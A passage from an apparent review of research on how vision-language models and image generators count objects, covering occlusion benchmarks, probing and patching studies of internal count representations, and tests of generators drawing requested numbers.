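The error of each answer is its distance from the true number divided by the sum of the two numbers. An answer of 16 when there are 20 objects has an error of 4/36, or 11 per cent. The drawings contained 10 objects on average, of which 2.73 were behind the box. A model that counted the visible objects perfectly and ignored the rest would have an error of roughly 2.73/17.27, or 16 per cent.

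GPT-4o's error on the drawings was 9.7 per cent and Qwen2-VL's was 11.7 per cent, so both seem to have accounted for some of the hidden objects. InternVL2 and Molmo, at about 18 per cent each, did no better than a system that ignored the hidden objects. People had an error of 0.9 per cent on a sample of 100 drawings.

On photographs, the hidden objects were a smaller part of the problem. GPT-4o's error was 13.3 per cent without the box and 14.8 per cent with it, so most of the error came from counting the visible objects. CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects, had a lower error than all four models even with the box present (10.3 per cent on the 149 photographs not used to train it). Giving the models CountGD's count of the visible objects helped them, but they still did worse than CountGD alone, so their guesses about the hidden objects made the answer worse than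 leaving those objects out.

A good score on CAPTURE would not prove that a model represents the hidden objects, because a solver can multiply rows by columns without representing any individual hidden object. GPT-4o tried a version of this on a picture of nuts. It calculated 36 nuts from six rows of six, added nine for the hidden part, and got 45 when the correct answer was 42.

All four models date from 2024, and counting visible objects has improved since. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that leading vision-language models often match or beat specialised counting programs if the prompt tells them to locate each object first. Gemini 3.7 Flash now gives the exact total for about half of Jia and colleagues' crowded photographs, which come from the same collection as CAPTURE's. This improvement removes much of the error GPT-4o made without the box, but not necessarily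 the error the box added.

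## Is the right count inside the model when the answer is wrong?

When a vision-language model reports four legs on a five-legged dog, it may never have formed the right count, or it may have formed it but lost it before answering. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers look for the count in the activations.

### Units tuned to number

The search for a count inside a model began with networks that couldn't answer questions. In 2012, Stoianov and Zorzi trained a small generative network to reconstruct 51,200 pictures of up to 32 objects, without telling it how many objects each one contained. According to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, a review, some of the network's units (the elements whose outputs make up its activations) came to respond to number and others to size. A number unit's output changed steadily in one direction as the number of objects grew.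 *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* reports that Stoianov and Zorzi then trained a simple readout on the activations to compare two sets. The readout's errors followed the same pattern as those of people and animals.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, found units that each preferred a particular number in a network trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. They removed the part that names the category and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures of 1 to 30 items. Some pictures had the same total dot area and density whatever the number, and others had varied shapes inside a group outline of constant size. Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) were number-tuned, meaning that their output depended reliably on the number of items but not on the type of picture.

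A unit tuned to eight responded most to eight dots and less to numbers further from eight. Units tuned to larger numbers responded to a wider range, in line with the proportional error of the approximate number system. Nasr and colleagues trained a small extra network on the tuned units' outputs to judge whether two pictures contained the same number of dots. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

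Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, replied that this sample of pictures was far too small for a network with so many units, and that the same analysis could find number units in a network with random weights. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found number-tuned units in AlexNet, an image classifier, even after shuffling its weights (*Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*). Nasr's own laboratory also found them in its network before training (*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*), although they were more erratic than after training and mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers.

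Zhang and Wu treat such units as a statistical artefact, while Jang and colleagues think they could explain why newborn animals have a sense of number. At the threshold Nasr and colleagues used, about 1 per cent of units, or 376, should pass by chance. They found 3,601, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. More likely, even random filters respond to things that vary with number, such as the total length of edges. In either case, finding number-tuned units in a network isn't evidence that it has learned to represent number.

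### Separate probes for the count and the answer

Vision-language models answer questions, so researchers can compare their answers with the activations behind them. These models process a picture and a question as one sequence, with a position for each patch, or small group of patches, and for each fragment of text. Every position has its own activations at every layer, and the model produces its answer from the last position. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) read the activations at that position in four small open models, two from the InternVL2 family and two from Qwen3-VL. They used four sets of drawn shapes and one set of photographs, with one to nine objects in each image.

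They trained three kinds of probe on the same activations, to predict the true count, the model's answer, and whether that answer would be wrong. Most versions of the true-count probe scored above 80 per cent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, and scores on Qwen3-VL-8B were nearly perfect. The true-count probes peaked in earlier layers than the answer probes, which peaked near the end. The right count therefore seems to be readable well before the model's answer forms.

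El-Shangiti and colleagues then asked whether the true-count probe and the answer probe read the same part of the activations. A probe is a grid of weights with one row per number, and the rows pick out directions in the activations. The researchers matched the main directions of the two probes as closely as possible and averaged the similarity of the matched pairs, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles. The average was close to 0 for two of the four probe designs, and higher but still limited for the linear designs. They conclude that the model holds the correct count in one part of its activations and builds its answer from another.

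Two probes can have low similarity and still read the same information, because activations with thousands of dimensions usually carry it in many directions. On one set of drawings, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 92 per cent of the time, so its two probes learned from almost identical labels. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two probes trained on the same labels from different random starts.

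The steering test is more direct. El-Shangiti and colleagues took InternVL2-1B, the smallest of the four models, and added a direction to its activations while it was working on a picture:

*x*′ = *x* + *α* · *s* · (*w*ₜ − *w*ₐ) / |*w*ₜ − *w*ₐ|

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w*ₜ and *w*ₐ are the probe's weights for the true count and for the number the model had given, *s* is the typical size of an activation, and *α* sets the strength of the push. Accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 per cent on pictures with varied colours and shapes, and by six to eight points on two other sets. Pushes in random directions left accuracy about the same or lowered it, and very strong pushes towards the true count also lowered it.

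So the direction influences the answer, but the researchers needed the right answer to choose the direction, so the gain doesn't show that the model already had the right count. Pushing a model towards "five" might make it report "five" whatever the picture contained. Even with this help, the push only reduced the error rate from 73% to 54%, or by about a quarter.

Their last experiment did not need the correct answers at test time. When the error probe predicted a mistake, the researchers asked the model again, repeating its answer and telling it the answer was definitely wrong. The largest gain was 15.6 percentage points, from 34.6 to 50.2 per cent, for InternVL2-4B on the drawings with varied colours and shapes. But most of this gain came from asking again. Accuracy rose to 45.7 per cent when they asked again about the same number of randomly chosen pictures, and to 50.9 per cent when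 they asked again about every picture.

Across all four models and all four sets of drawings, the average gain was 5.3 points with the probe and about 1.9 with random choice. The probe mattered most for InternVL2-1B, whose accuracy on three of the four sets didn't improve when the researchers asked again about everything. The error probe evidently detects something useful, but it may not be a conflict between the count and the answer. Models make more mistakes on crowded pictures, so a probe can predict errors by detecting crowding. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect that the error probes they trained on the models' vision networks do this, and a probe on the language model could use the same cue.

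### Detecting the objects without adding them up

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, placed the failure at the last step, where the model turns a quantity into a number word. They built a small vision-language model from scratch, so they knew what it had been trained on. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures showed Go boards with no more than 49 black stones. They varied the number of white stones so that the model couldn't rely on how full the board was.

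The model counted perfectly up to 49 stones. From 50 its accuracy dropped to zero, although it could still count 99 characters in text. When it failed, it tended to answer 49 or a small number such as 5 or 6, or to give no answer, rather than narrowly miss the correct count.

Pang and colleagues then trained a probe to detect whether a single patch contained a black stone, and added up its detections over the board. This total, which they call the hidden number, matched the true number up to 120 stones. On boards within the model's counting range, they blocked its attention to a few of the detected stones. Its answer fell by the number blocked almost every time for up to three stones, and about three-quarters of the time for five. The model therefore uses the patches that the probe identifies.

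However, the hidden number is a sum that the researchers calculated, not a state of the model. Their probe shows that the model detects each stone. This is a kind of individuation, but an easy one because every stone filled exactly one patch. A model could detect all 75 stones without representing the number 75.

A comparison task gives better evidence of quantity. Pang and colleagues trained the model to say whether a board and a list of characters contained the same number of items, again with at most 49 stones. It was right more than 70 per cent of the time with 50 to 99 stones, but its accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent, from 100 stones. So the model had some usable information about quantities that it couldn't name, but 70 per cent is far below the perfect score of the hidden number.

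The same analysis was repeated on Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger open model, with up to 20 stones on a smaller board. The accuracy of the model's answers fell steeply after five stones, while the count decoded from its hidden states was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The probe's accuracy stayed above 99 per cent through the first 40 layers of the language model and declined slightly in the last 20.

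Pang and colleagues argue that models learn separate number systems for pictures and for text, and can connect them only for quantities they have seen labelled in pictures. In 74 per cent of cases, the attention heads essential for counting stones in their small model had no overlap with those essential for counting characters. Their argument explains the collapse at 50 well, but it is less convincing for Qwen3-VL, which must have seen many labelled pictures of eight or ten things in training.

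### The handover from picture to text

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, traced the count through Qwen2.5-VL-7B by activation patching, the method Assouel and colleagues used to trace binding. They made 100 pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of dots, for example three and five. They ran the model on one picture, replaced the activations at chosen positions in one layer with those from the other picture, and recorded how often the answer changed to match the other picture.

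In about the first 14 of the model's 28 layers, copying the activations at the image positions reliably changed the answer, while copying those at the last position of the prompt had little effect. From layer 15, the effect of the image positions dropped sharply and that of the last position rose, peaking at layer 23. The count therefore seems to move from the image positions to the last position between layers 15 and 22. The correct number word entered the model's ten most likely outputs somewhere between layers 19 and 26, and became the most likely at layer 27 or 28. Che and colleagues found the same shift in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, but not in the older LLaVA-1.5.

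They also probed the patches of the objects themselves. A probe for whether two patches belonged to the same object improved gradually through the early and middle layers. A probe for the total did poorly at first and improved abruptly between layers 15 and 23. In this model, separating the objects comes before representing how many there are, as one would expect if the model builds the total from individual objects.

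Che and colleagues object to studies that rely on probes alone because, with simple drawings, a linear probe can read the count with over 99 per cent accuracy before the language model has processed the picture. Their plot of the activations suggests that the internal count is itself imprecise. Pictures of one to four dots formed separate clusters, while the clusters for larger numbers overlapped more and more. This resembles subitizing followed by estimation, though projecting thousands of dimensions onto two can make separate clusters appear to overlap.

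### Repeated actions in video

Counting push-ups in a video requires a running total, because no single frame contains the answer. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) cut exercise videos into clips with exactly 1 to 20 repetitions and trained a linear probe on two open models, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe read the final layer at the last position of the prompt, where it used the activations that the model's last step converts into a word. That step is also linear, so the probe had no more computing power than the model itself.

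On clips spread evenly over the 20 counts, Cosmos-Reason2's answers were wrong by 3.91 repetitions on average and the probe by 2.49. For Qwen3-VL, the average error was 7.88 for the answers and 3.05 for the probe. Always answering "ten" would give an average error of 5, so Qwen3-VL's answers were worse than a constant guess. They clustered on a few numbers, whatever the video showed. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared only the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL usually ranked "fifteen" highest and Cosmos-Reason2 usually ranked "eighteen" highest.

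Longer clips contain more repetitions, so the probe might have been detecting duration rather than count. But a predictor that used only duration did much worse than the probe, and the probe's estimates still tracked the true count after the researchers controlled for duration. They also generated four-second clips in which a simple event, such as a disc flashing, repeated. On clips with 7 to 20 repetitions, the two models' answers were almost never within one of the true count, while the probes' estimates were within one more than 90 per cent of the time.

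Some generated clips contain more flashes than the models received frames, which weakens the evidence from them. The standard input was 16 frames per clip, and Cosmos-Reason2, at four frames a second, also received about 16 from a four-second clip. The models therefore can't have received a view of every flash in a clip with 20, so the probe must have picked up some other trace of the flash rate in the sampled frames. The evidence from Cosmos-Reason2 on real videos is cleaner, because the model usually received more than 50 frames per clip.

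### Where does the count get lost?

All four studies find that activations contain more information about the count than the answers do. They also agree that the vision network is not the main problem, at least with small numbers of simple, well-separated objects. They disagree about what happens after the vision network, partly because they read activations at different positions.

Pang and colleagues read activations at the image patches, where the count may exist only as separate detections that the model never adds up. El-Shangiti and colleagues, and Khoshnoodi and Bargal, read them at the last position, where the model has already combined information from the whole input. A count found there is much closer to a single state that represents a number. If that count is exact, the model loses it in the last step, when it turns activations into a word.

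Che and colleagues' overlapping clusters suggest that the exact count is lost earlier in the model, because a model can't report an exact number from an imprecise representation of it. This fits the behavioural evidence that errors grow with the number of objects. It fits less well with the nearly perfect accuracy of the probes on Qwen3-VL-8B, unless those probes relied on cues that make simple drawings easy to sort.

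The cause may also differ between models and tasks. Repeatedly answering with the same number, such as "fifteen", or giving the familiar number for an altered animal or logo, suggests that the error occurs when the model chooses a word. Small, evenly spread errors on plain dots look more like the result of an imprecise total inside the model.

### Readable but unused, used but hard to read

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show why none of these probe results can settle the question. They trained a 12-layer vision model further to count between 1 and 10 black squares and rectangles, until it made no mistakes. Each object covered whole patches, and the model gave its answer from a summary position like DINOv2's.

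The researchers showed the model a picture of a square and a rectangle, and it answered two. When they showed it the same picture without the rectangle, it answered one. They then copied activations between the two runs, one layer at a time.

| What they copied | From | Into | Answer changed | Layers where this worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | two-object picture | one-object picture | 1 to 2 | early |
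| Blank patches in the rectangle's place | one-object picture | two-object picture | 2 to 1 | early |
| Square | two-object picture | one-object picture | 1 to 2 | middle |
| Square | one-object picture | two-object picture | 2 to 1 | middle |
| Summary | two-object picture | one-object picture | 1 to 2 | last |
| Summary | one-object picture | two-object picture | 2 to 1 | last |

The results for the rectangle and the blank patches are easy to explain. In the early layers each patch mainly describes its own part of the picture, so copying the rectangle amounts to adding it to the picture. The results for the square are surprising, because both pictures contain the same square in the same place. By the middle layers, its patch must contain information about the rest of the scene, and the model must use that information.

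Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the total count from the same positions. In the middle layers, where copying the square changed the answer, probes on object patches predicted the count poorly. In the last layers, they were over 90 per cent accurate, yet copying those patches did not change the answer. By then, probes could predict the count even from blank patches. Similarly, a probe could predict the count from the summary with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the summary changed the answer only near the end.

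With more objects, the middle-layer patches pushed the answer towards the source picture's count but did not contain that count exactly. In one test, the source picture had three objects and the target picture had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activations raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. With four objects in the source, copying the rectangle and one square raised the answer to three in layers 6 and 7 (counting from 0), and the effect was gone by layer 9.

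In an account they call preliminary, Huang and Chang suggest that the summary collects information from the object patches in the middle layers and has finished by the last ones, where the count still visible in the patches is a leftover. Their model is small and learned only to count two shapes, from 750 pictures, so the layers involved probably won't be the same in a large vision-language model. A researcher using only probes would have picked out the last-layer patches, which don't affect the answer, and dismissed the middle-layer patches, which do.

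### What a probe needs before it shows that a model has the count

Since the pixels also contain the count, a probe that reads the right number still needs several controls.

- **A baseline without the model's work.** The probe should do better than the same kind of probe trained on the pixels, on the earliest layers, or on a network with random weights. Khoshnoodi and Bargal's results show why. After the first block of Cosmos-Reason2, their probe's error was already 2.91, well below the 3.91 of the model's answers. The rest of the network lowered it only to 2.49.
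- **Shuffled labels.** Khoshnoodi and Bargal also trained a probe on clips with randomly reassigned counts, and it did no better than guessing. This rules out a probe that memorises its training examples, but not one that reads duration or crowding.
- **Number separated from everything else.** The pictures need the same controls for area and density as in tests of infants. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, built a set of pictures for this purpose, which let them measure how much each of these features affected the judgements of people and networks. The probe should also work on kinds of object that it didn't encounter in training.
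- **A total inside the model.** The probe should read the number from the model's own state, unlike Pang and colleagues' hidden number.
- **An intervention.** Changing what the probe reads should change the model's answer to match, including when the new number is wrong for the picture. A random direction is a weak comparison, because almost any random change to the activations will do nothing or do harm.

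No study described here meets all five conditions. Che and colleagues' patching comes closest to meeting the fifth, since copying activations from a picture of five dots can make the model answer "five" about a picture of three dots. But patching copies everything at a position, so it doesn't isolate the count.

El-Shangiti and colleagues' steering experiment could be a much stronger test if they pushed the activations towards the number the probe reads from them, instead of the number they know to be correct. If accuracy still rose, the correction would have come from information already in the model.

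## Can image generators draw the number of objects requested?

An image generator must turn a number in a prompt into that many separate objects. Before generators could follow written prompts, Zhao, Ren and colleagues tested whether a network could learn a number from pictures alone in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018). They trained small generators on at least 100,000 pictures that all contained the same number of objects, such as six dots in random colours and positions.

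The networks trained on six dots drew anywhere from four to nine. Those trained on computer-drawn scenes with two solid objects also drew other numbers. The numbers drawn centred on the training number, or slightly above it, and spread more widely for larger numbers, as monkeys' judgements of number do. Networks trained on pictures of either two or four objects most often drew three, which no training picture contained. Similarly, networks trained on discs that were 30 or 40 per cent red most often drew discs that were 35 per cent red.

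If these networks had exact concepts of number, they should not draw seven dots in place of six, or three as a compromise between two and four. They seem to have learned number as a matter of degree, like the share of red in a disc. They did control the total to some extent. If the dots had appeared independently, with an average of six per picture, nearly a quarter of the pictures would have had fewer than four dots or more than nine.

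### Knower-levels

Generators that accept prompts can take the same give-N task as children. In *Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?*, Rane, Ku and colleagues (2024) gave it to three versions of Parti, a 2022 Google image generator, with 350 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training). All three could count to some extent, and the middle version did much better than the smallest. They counted less well when the prompt described the objects with unusual adjectives. Someone who understands "four" can apply it to any four things, so the models' use of number words probably depended on familiar phrasing.

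Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, scored three image generators by a rule that psychologists use for children. A generator is a four-knower if it draws four things at least 67 per cent of the time when asked for four, and draws four no more than half as often when asked for another number. Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) was a two-knower, DALL-E 2 (2022) a three-knower and DALL-E 3 (2023) a four-knower. When asked for one to ten apples, people, butterflies or dots, they drew the exact number 33, 39 and 48 per cent of the time, respectively.

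These scores are probably too high, because the researchers, who counted the objects by hand, replaced any picture that was too ambiguous to count or had more than 20 objects. All the pictures with more than 20 objects were wrong, since no request exceeded ten. When the prompt asked for eight, nine or ten dots, Stable Diffusion usually drew more than 30. DALL-E 2 sometimes drew the wrong number of dots in the shape of the requested digit, such as an 8, so it had linked the numeral to the digit's shape as well as to a quantity.

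DALL-E 3's errors resembled those of the approximate number system, in which errors grow in proportion to the number. For errors of this kind, a graph of the logarithm of their spread against the logarithm of the average number drawn is a straight line with a slope of 1. DALL-E 3's slopes were between 0.85 and 1.10 for all four kinds of object. The two older generators fitted this pattern for some kinds of object but not others.

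By the same rule, GPT-4V and an early version of Gemini were six-knowers when asked how many things were in a picture. Children don't go through a six-knower stage, because they usually understand counting by then. A model's knower-level therefore shows up to what number it is accurate, but not that it understands numbers as a child at that level does.

Kajić, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, introduced a larger test called GeckoNum. They gave 1,386 prompts to 12 generators released up to 2024, and five people who had not seen the prompts judged each picture. The best generator, DALL-E 3, drew the exact number 45 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from one object to two, by 9 from two to three, and by 23 from three to four. All 12 did worst when asked for zero objects, and even DALL-E 3 consistently failed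 to draw a watermelon with no seeds.

Ten of the 12 generators did better on small numbers when the prompt used words ("three") instead of digits, and nine did better with common nouns than with rare ones. DALL-E 3 showed neither difference. Kajić and colleagues conclude that the models do not form abstract representations of number. The effect of rare nouns is weak evidence for this, because a generator that draws cats well but axolotls poorly will seem to miscount axolotls.

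### What newer generators do

In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave newer generators GeckoNum's simplest prompts, such as "7 kangaroos", and counted the objects by hand. The table shows the percentage of pictures with exactly the requested number. Each percentage is based on 80 pictures for requests up to five and 40 for larger ones. GPT-4o's image generator is OpenAI's successor to DALL-E 3. The last column shows results for a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that was trained further with rewards for getting small numbers right.

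| Objects requested | GPT-4o | FLUX.1 [pro] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 82.5 | 97.5 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 76.3 | 95 |
| 5 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 43.8 |
| 6 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 30 |
| 7 | 55 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 57.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 65 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

GPT-4o passed the 67 per cent accuracy threshold for requests of up to five objects. Above five, its accuracy did not decline smoothly, as it would if the model were estimating the number. Both GPT-4o and FLUX.1 [pro] did better on nine objects than on eight, possibly because nine fit into a familiar three-by-three grid. Both did very badly on ten.

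The rewarded version of Stable Diffusion falls from 95 per cent accuracy at four objects to 44 per cent at five. In an infant, a sharp limit at such a small number suggests object files, a separate system for small sets, but here it probably reflects the range of numbers in the reward training. A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has such a system unless researchers know how often each number appeared in training.

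Larger requests were much harder. Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, tested 15 generators, including Google's Imagen 3 and xAI's Grok 3, on requests for 1 to 15 objects. Each generator had four attempts at every prompt and passed if at least one was right. Imagen 3 did best, with 43 per cent, and most generators scored below 10 per cent on requests for 11 to 15 objects. If the attempts were independent, a 10 per cent pass rate means that about 2.6 per cent of individual pictures were right. Splitting a large request into smaller groups in the prompt generally didn't help.

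Generators have since become better at drawing small numbers of objects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, checked pictures from three open generators by eye. The prompts asked for two to four objects, such as chairs, or for one object with three to six parts, such as a dresser with five drawers. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 was right 92 per cent of the time, Z-Image 71 per cent and FLUX.2 [dev] 67 per cent. Some prompts asked for a number that is common in photographs, such as three blades on a wind turbine, so a generator could get them right without using the number in the prompt.

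Open image generators still mostly fail to draw exact numbers of objects between 12 and 30, but they fail in different ways. In Yue and Vance's study, people counted the objects in generated images. As the requested number increased, the typical count rose to between 16 and 20 in Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein], stayed between 4.5 and 8.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and fell in FLUX.1 [dev], to one or two objects when the prompt asked for 30.

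More training examples don't seem to be enough to make image generators draw the right number of objects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues made training pictures by pasting 1 to 50 drawings of an animal or other object onto a grey background, so they knew the exact number in each. They trained three generators further, with 2.5, 8 and 12 billion parameters, on up to 500,000 of these pictures. Before this training, the largest, FLUX.1 [dev], was wrong by 13.8 objects on average. Training on 1,000 pictures reduced the error to 4.3, but training on 500,000 left it at 4.5. None of the trained generators drew the exact number more than 23 per cent of the time.

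FLUX.1 [dev] had evidently learned roughly how many objects to draw. After training on 5,000 pictures, its average error was 2.0 objects for requests between 10 and 20, 3.4 between 20 and 30, and 7.6 above 30. These errors are about 13, 14 and 19 per cent of the middle of each range, so they grew nearly in proportion to the number requested, much as in the 2018 networks. But the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, and more thorough training might reduce the errors.

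### Requests for up to 100 objects

*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test so far. It uses 640,000 prompts, written from templates, that cover 1,600 kinds of object and every number from 1 to 100. Half of the prompts leave the arrangement open, and the rest ask for a grid, a scene or a random arrangement. Half also ask for flaws such as blurred or overlapping objects. *NumBench* ran all the prompts on two open generators and on two methods that modify a generator, CountGen (for exact numbers) and Bounded Attention (for keeping objects apart). It ran a sample of 3,200 prompts on five commercial systems.

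Three detectors, programs that find objects in a picture, counted the objects drawn. The score is 1 minus the error as a share of the number requested, with a minimum of 0. A picture with 15 objects scores 0.75 if the request was for 20. The table gives average scores for prompts with one kind of object. The last row gives the calculated score that a program would get if it ignored the request and always drew 16 objects, assuming the detectors found them all.

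| Generator | 1–25 requested | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| CountGen | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Always 16 objects | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Every generator's score falls steeply as the requested number rises, but so does the score of a program that always draws 16 objects, because 16 is a smaller share of a larger request. SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev] do no better than this program above 25 objects, and the two specialised methods do no better above 75. Yue and Vance make a similar point about requests for 12 to 30 objects, where always drawing 16 gives an average error of 27 per cent, while a system that loosely follows the request could have an error of 38 per cent. Scores of this kind therefore can't show whether a generator uses the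 requested number at all.

The commercial systems also did badly. On a version of the score that gives uncertain detections less weight, none reached 0.75 for requests of up to 25 objects, and all scored 0.16 or less for requests of more than 75. However, NumBench is poor evidence about the newest generators. Its OpenAI pictures date from early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3, and its other commercial pictures come from various dates up to July 2026.

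The scores for very large numbers are also rough. Three people counted the objects in 14,400 of the pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.82 for requests for up to 25 objects, 0.58 for 26 to 50, and 0.33 above 75. The detectors' counts correlated with people's counts at above 0.8 for up to 50 objects, but at about 0.4 above 75.

The number of objects requested affected scores most, followed by their arrangement. Prompts that asked for a grid averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for a scene and 0.32 for a random arrangement.

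### Objects that merge

Wadhwa and colleagues offer a model that could explain both effects. Suppose that a picture has room for *M* separate objects at the size the generator draws them, and that the generator places *n* objects in these regions at random. Two objects that land in the same region merge into one. Any given region stays empty with probability (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ, so the expected number of visible objects is

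visible = *M* × (1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ)

With 50 regions, the model gives these results:

| Objects placed | Visible on average | Lost on average | Chance that none merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 81% |
| 10 | 9.15 | 0.85 | 38% |
| 20 | 16.6 | 3.4 | 1% |
| 40 | 27.7 | 12.3 | almost 0 |

Any two objects can collide, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with 10 objects to 190 with 20, so doubling the request from 10 to 20 objects roughly quadruples the number lost. A more orderly arrangement reduces the losses, and a perfect grid eliminates them. If each object has a 50 per cent chance of going straight to an empty region and otherwise lands at random, the loss at 20 objects falls from 3.4 to 1.8.

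This fits the advantage of grids, but grids may also score better because their objects are larger or their backgrounds plainer, which makes detection easier. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't explain pictures with too many objects, since collisions only remove objects. Kajić and colleagues found that all 12 of their generators tended to draw too many. The model also can't explain why a generator draws the wrong kind of thing or prefers a common number.

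Collisions also cannot explain why FLUX.1 [dev] draws fewer objects when asked for more, because placing another object never reduces the number of occupied regions. The collision model assumes that the generator starts with the right number of objects and loses some as they merge. A generator with no internal state representing "thirty" would fail before any objects could merge.

### When programs do the counting

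Large tests rely on automatic counting, and counting errors can change their conclusions. The detector Grounding DINO counted fewer objects in FLUX.2 [klein]'s pictures when the prompt asked for 25 than when it asked for 12, whereas people counted more. Yue and Vance therefore compared generators using human counts.

Calibrating the object detector used to count can help for small numbers. In the published version of their study, *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, Testolin and colleagues (2025) adjusted the detector Grounding DINO on 4,000 hand-labelled pictures until its average error was 5 per cent. They used it to test newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX, on requests for up to ten objects. Even the most advanced generators were again unreliable, and the researchers concluded that making models larger may not be enough to produce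 systematic counting.

Vision-language models, now common as automatic judges, can distort comparisons between generators. Li, Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of judge and instructions on the same pictures. People had scored Qwen-Image-2512 about 25 percentage points above FLUX.2 [dev]. Every combination shrank this gap, by 7.5 to 25 points.

People scored Z-Image about five points above FLUX.2 [dev], but all four automatic judging set-ups that the researchers tried on both generators ranked FLUX.2 [dev] higher. Much of the disagreement came from pictures of traffic lights. FLUX.2 [dev] often drew several sets of lights on one pole, and people accepted only 16 per cent of its traffic-light pictures as countable, while the automatic judges accepted many of the pictures that people rejected. The human scores came from the researchers, and five points is a small lead, so Z-Image may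 not be better in general.

Stronger judges made mistakes too. GPT-5.5 counted the leaflets correctly in only 60 per cent of the clover pictures that people had accepted.

### Generators that plan and check

Some commercial generators now write out a plan before they draw and inspect the result afterwards. *Banana100* (2026) describes an example of Google's Nano Banana Pro reproducing a painting. The summary of the model's reasoning first covers where to place the bird, the fruit and other items, and then compares the new picture with the original.

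A system could make up for a poor generator by drawing several pictures and counting the objects in each. If a generator draws the right number 20 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct picture 89 per cent of the time. The system then needs a reliable counter to find it. Even the best vision-language models usually miscount very crowded photographs, so checking should help mainly with small numbers. A correct picture would show that the whole system can handle the number, but not that the generator represents it.

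There is little direct evidence on how well the newest commercial generators draw a requested number of objects. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) instead tested whether they could mark every object in existing pictures with a dot. The number of objects marked was off by an average of 7.3 for Nano Banana 2, 7.6 for Nano Banana Pro and 8.6 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered with a number instead of marking the picture, was off by 4.4. The test measures how well a generator can match one mark to one object, which is only part of what it needs to draw a requested number.

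*ABACUS* (2026) includes 600 pictures that Seedream 4.0, a commercial generator from ByteDance, edited in response to requests for a specific number of objects. People counted the objects, and the number rarely matched the request. Seedream 4.0 is older than GPT-Image-2, and changing the number of objects in an existing scene may be harder than drawing them from scratch.

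## What does a number word do inside an image generator?

For a number like twenty, a score for exact matches can't distinguish an image generator that roughly follows the number in the prompt from one that draws about the same number of objects whatever number is requested. The first might usually draw between 13 and 31 objects, so both will rarely draw exactly twenty. When Yue and Vance simulated the first kind, it was exactly right on only 5 to 7 per cent of requests for 12 to 30 objects. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was right on 4 per cent, so by that measure it could be either kind.

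### Changing only the number

Yue and Vance separated the two by keeping the object and the starting noise fixed and changing only the number in the prompt. They compared pairs of pictures made from the same noise, left out pairs with equal counts, and calculated the share in which the larger request produced more objects, which they call the order. It is 1 if the larger request always produces more objects and 0.5 if the number has no consistent effect. For example, if requests for 12, 16 and 20 produce 9, 14 and 11 objects, every count is wrong, but the larger request produces more objects in two of the three pairs, so the order is 2/3. Some noises produce large objects that leave little room for others, but this affects both pictures in a pair.

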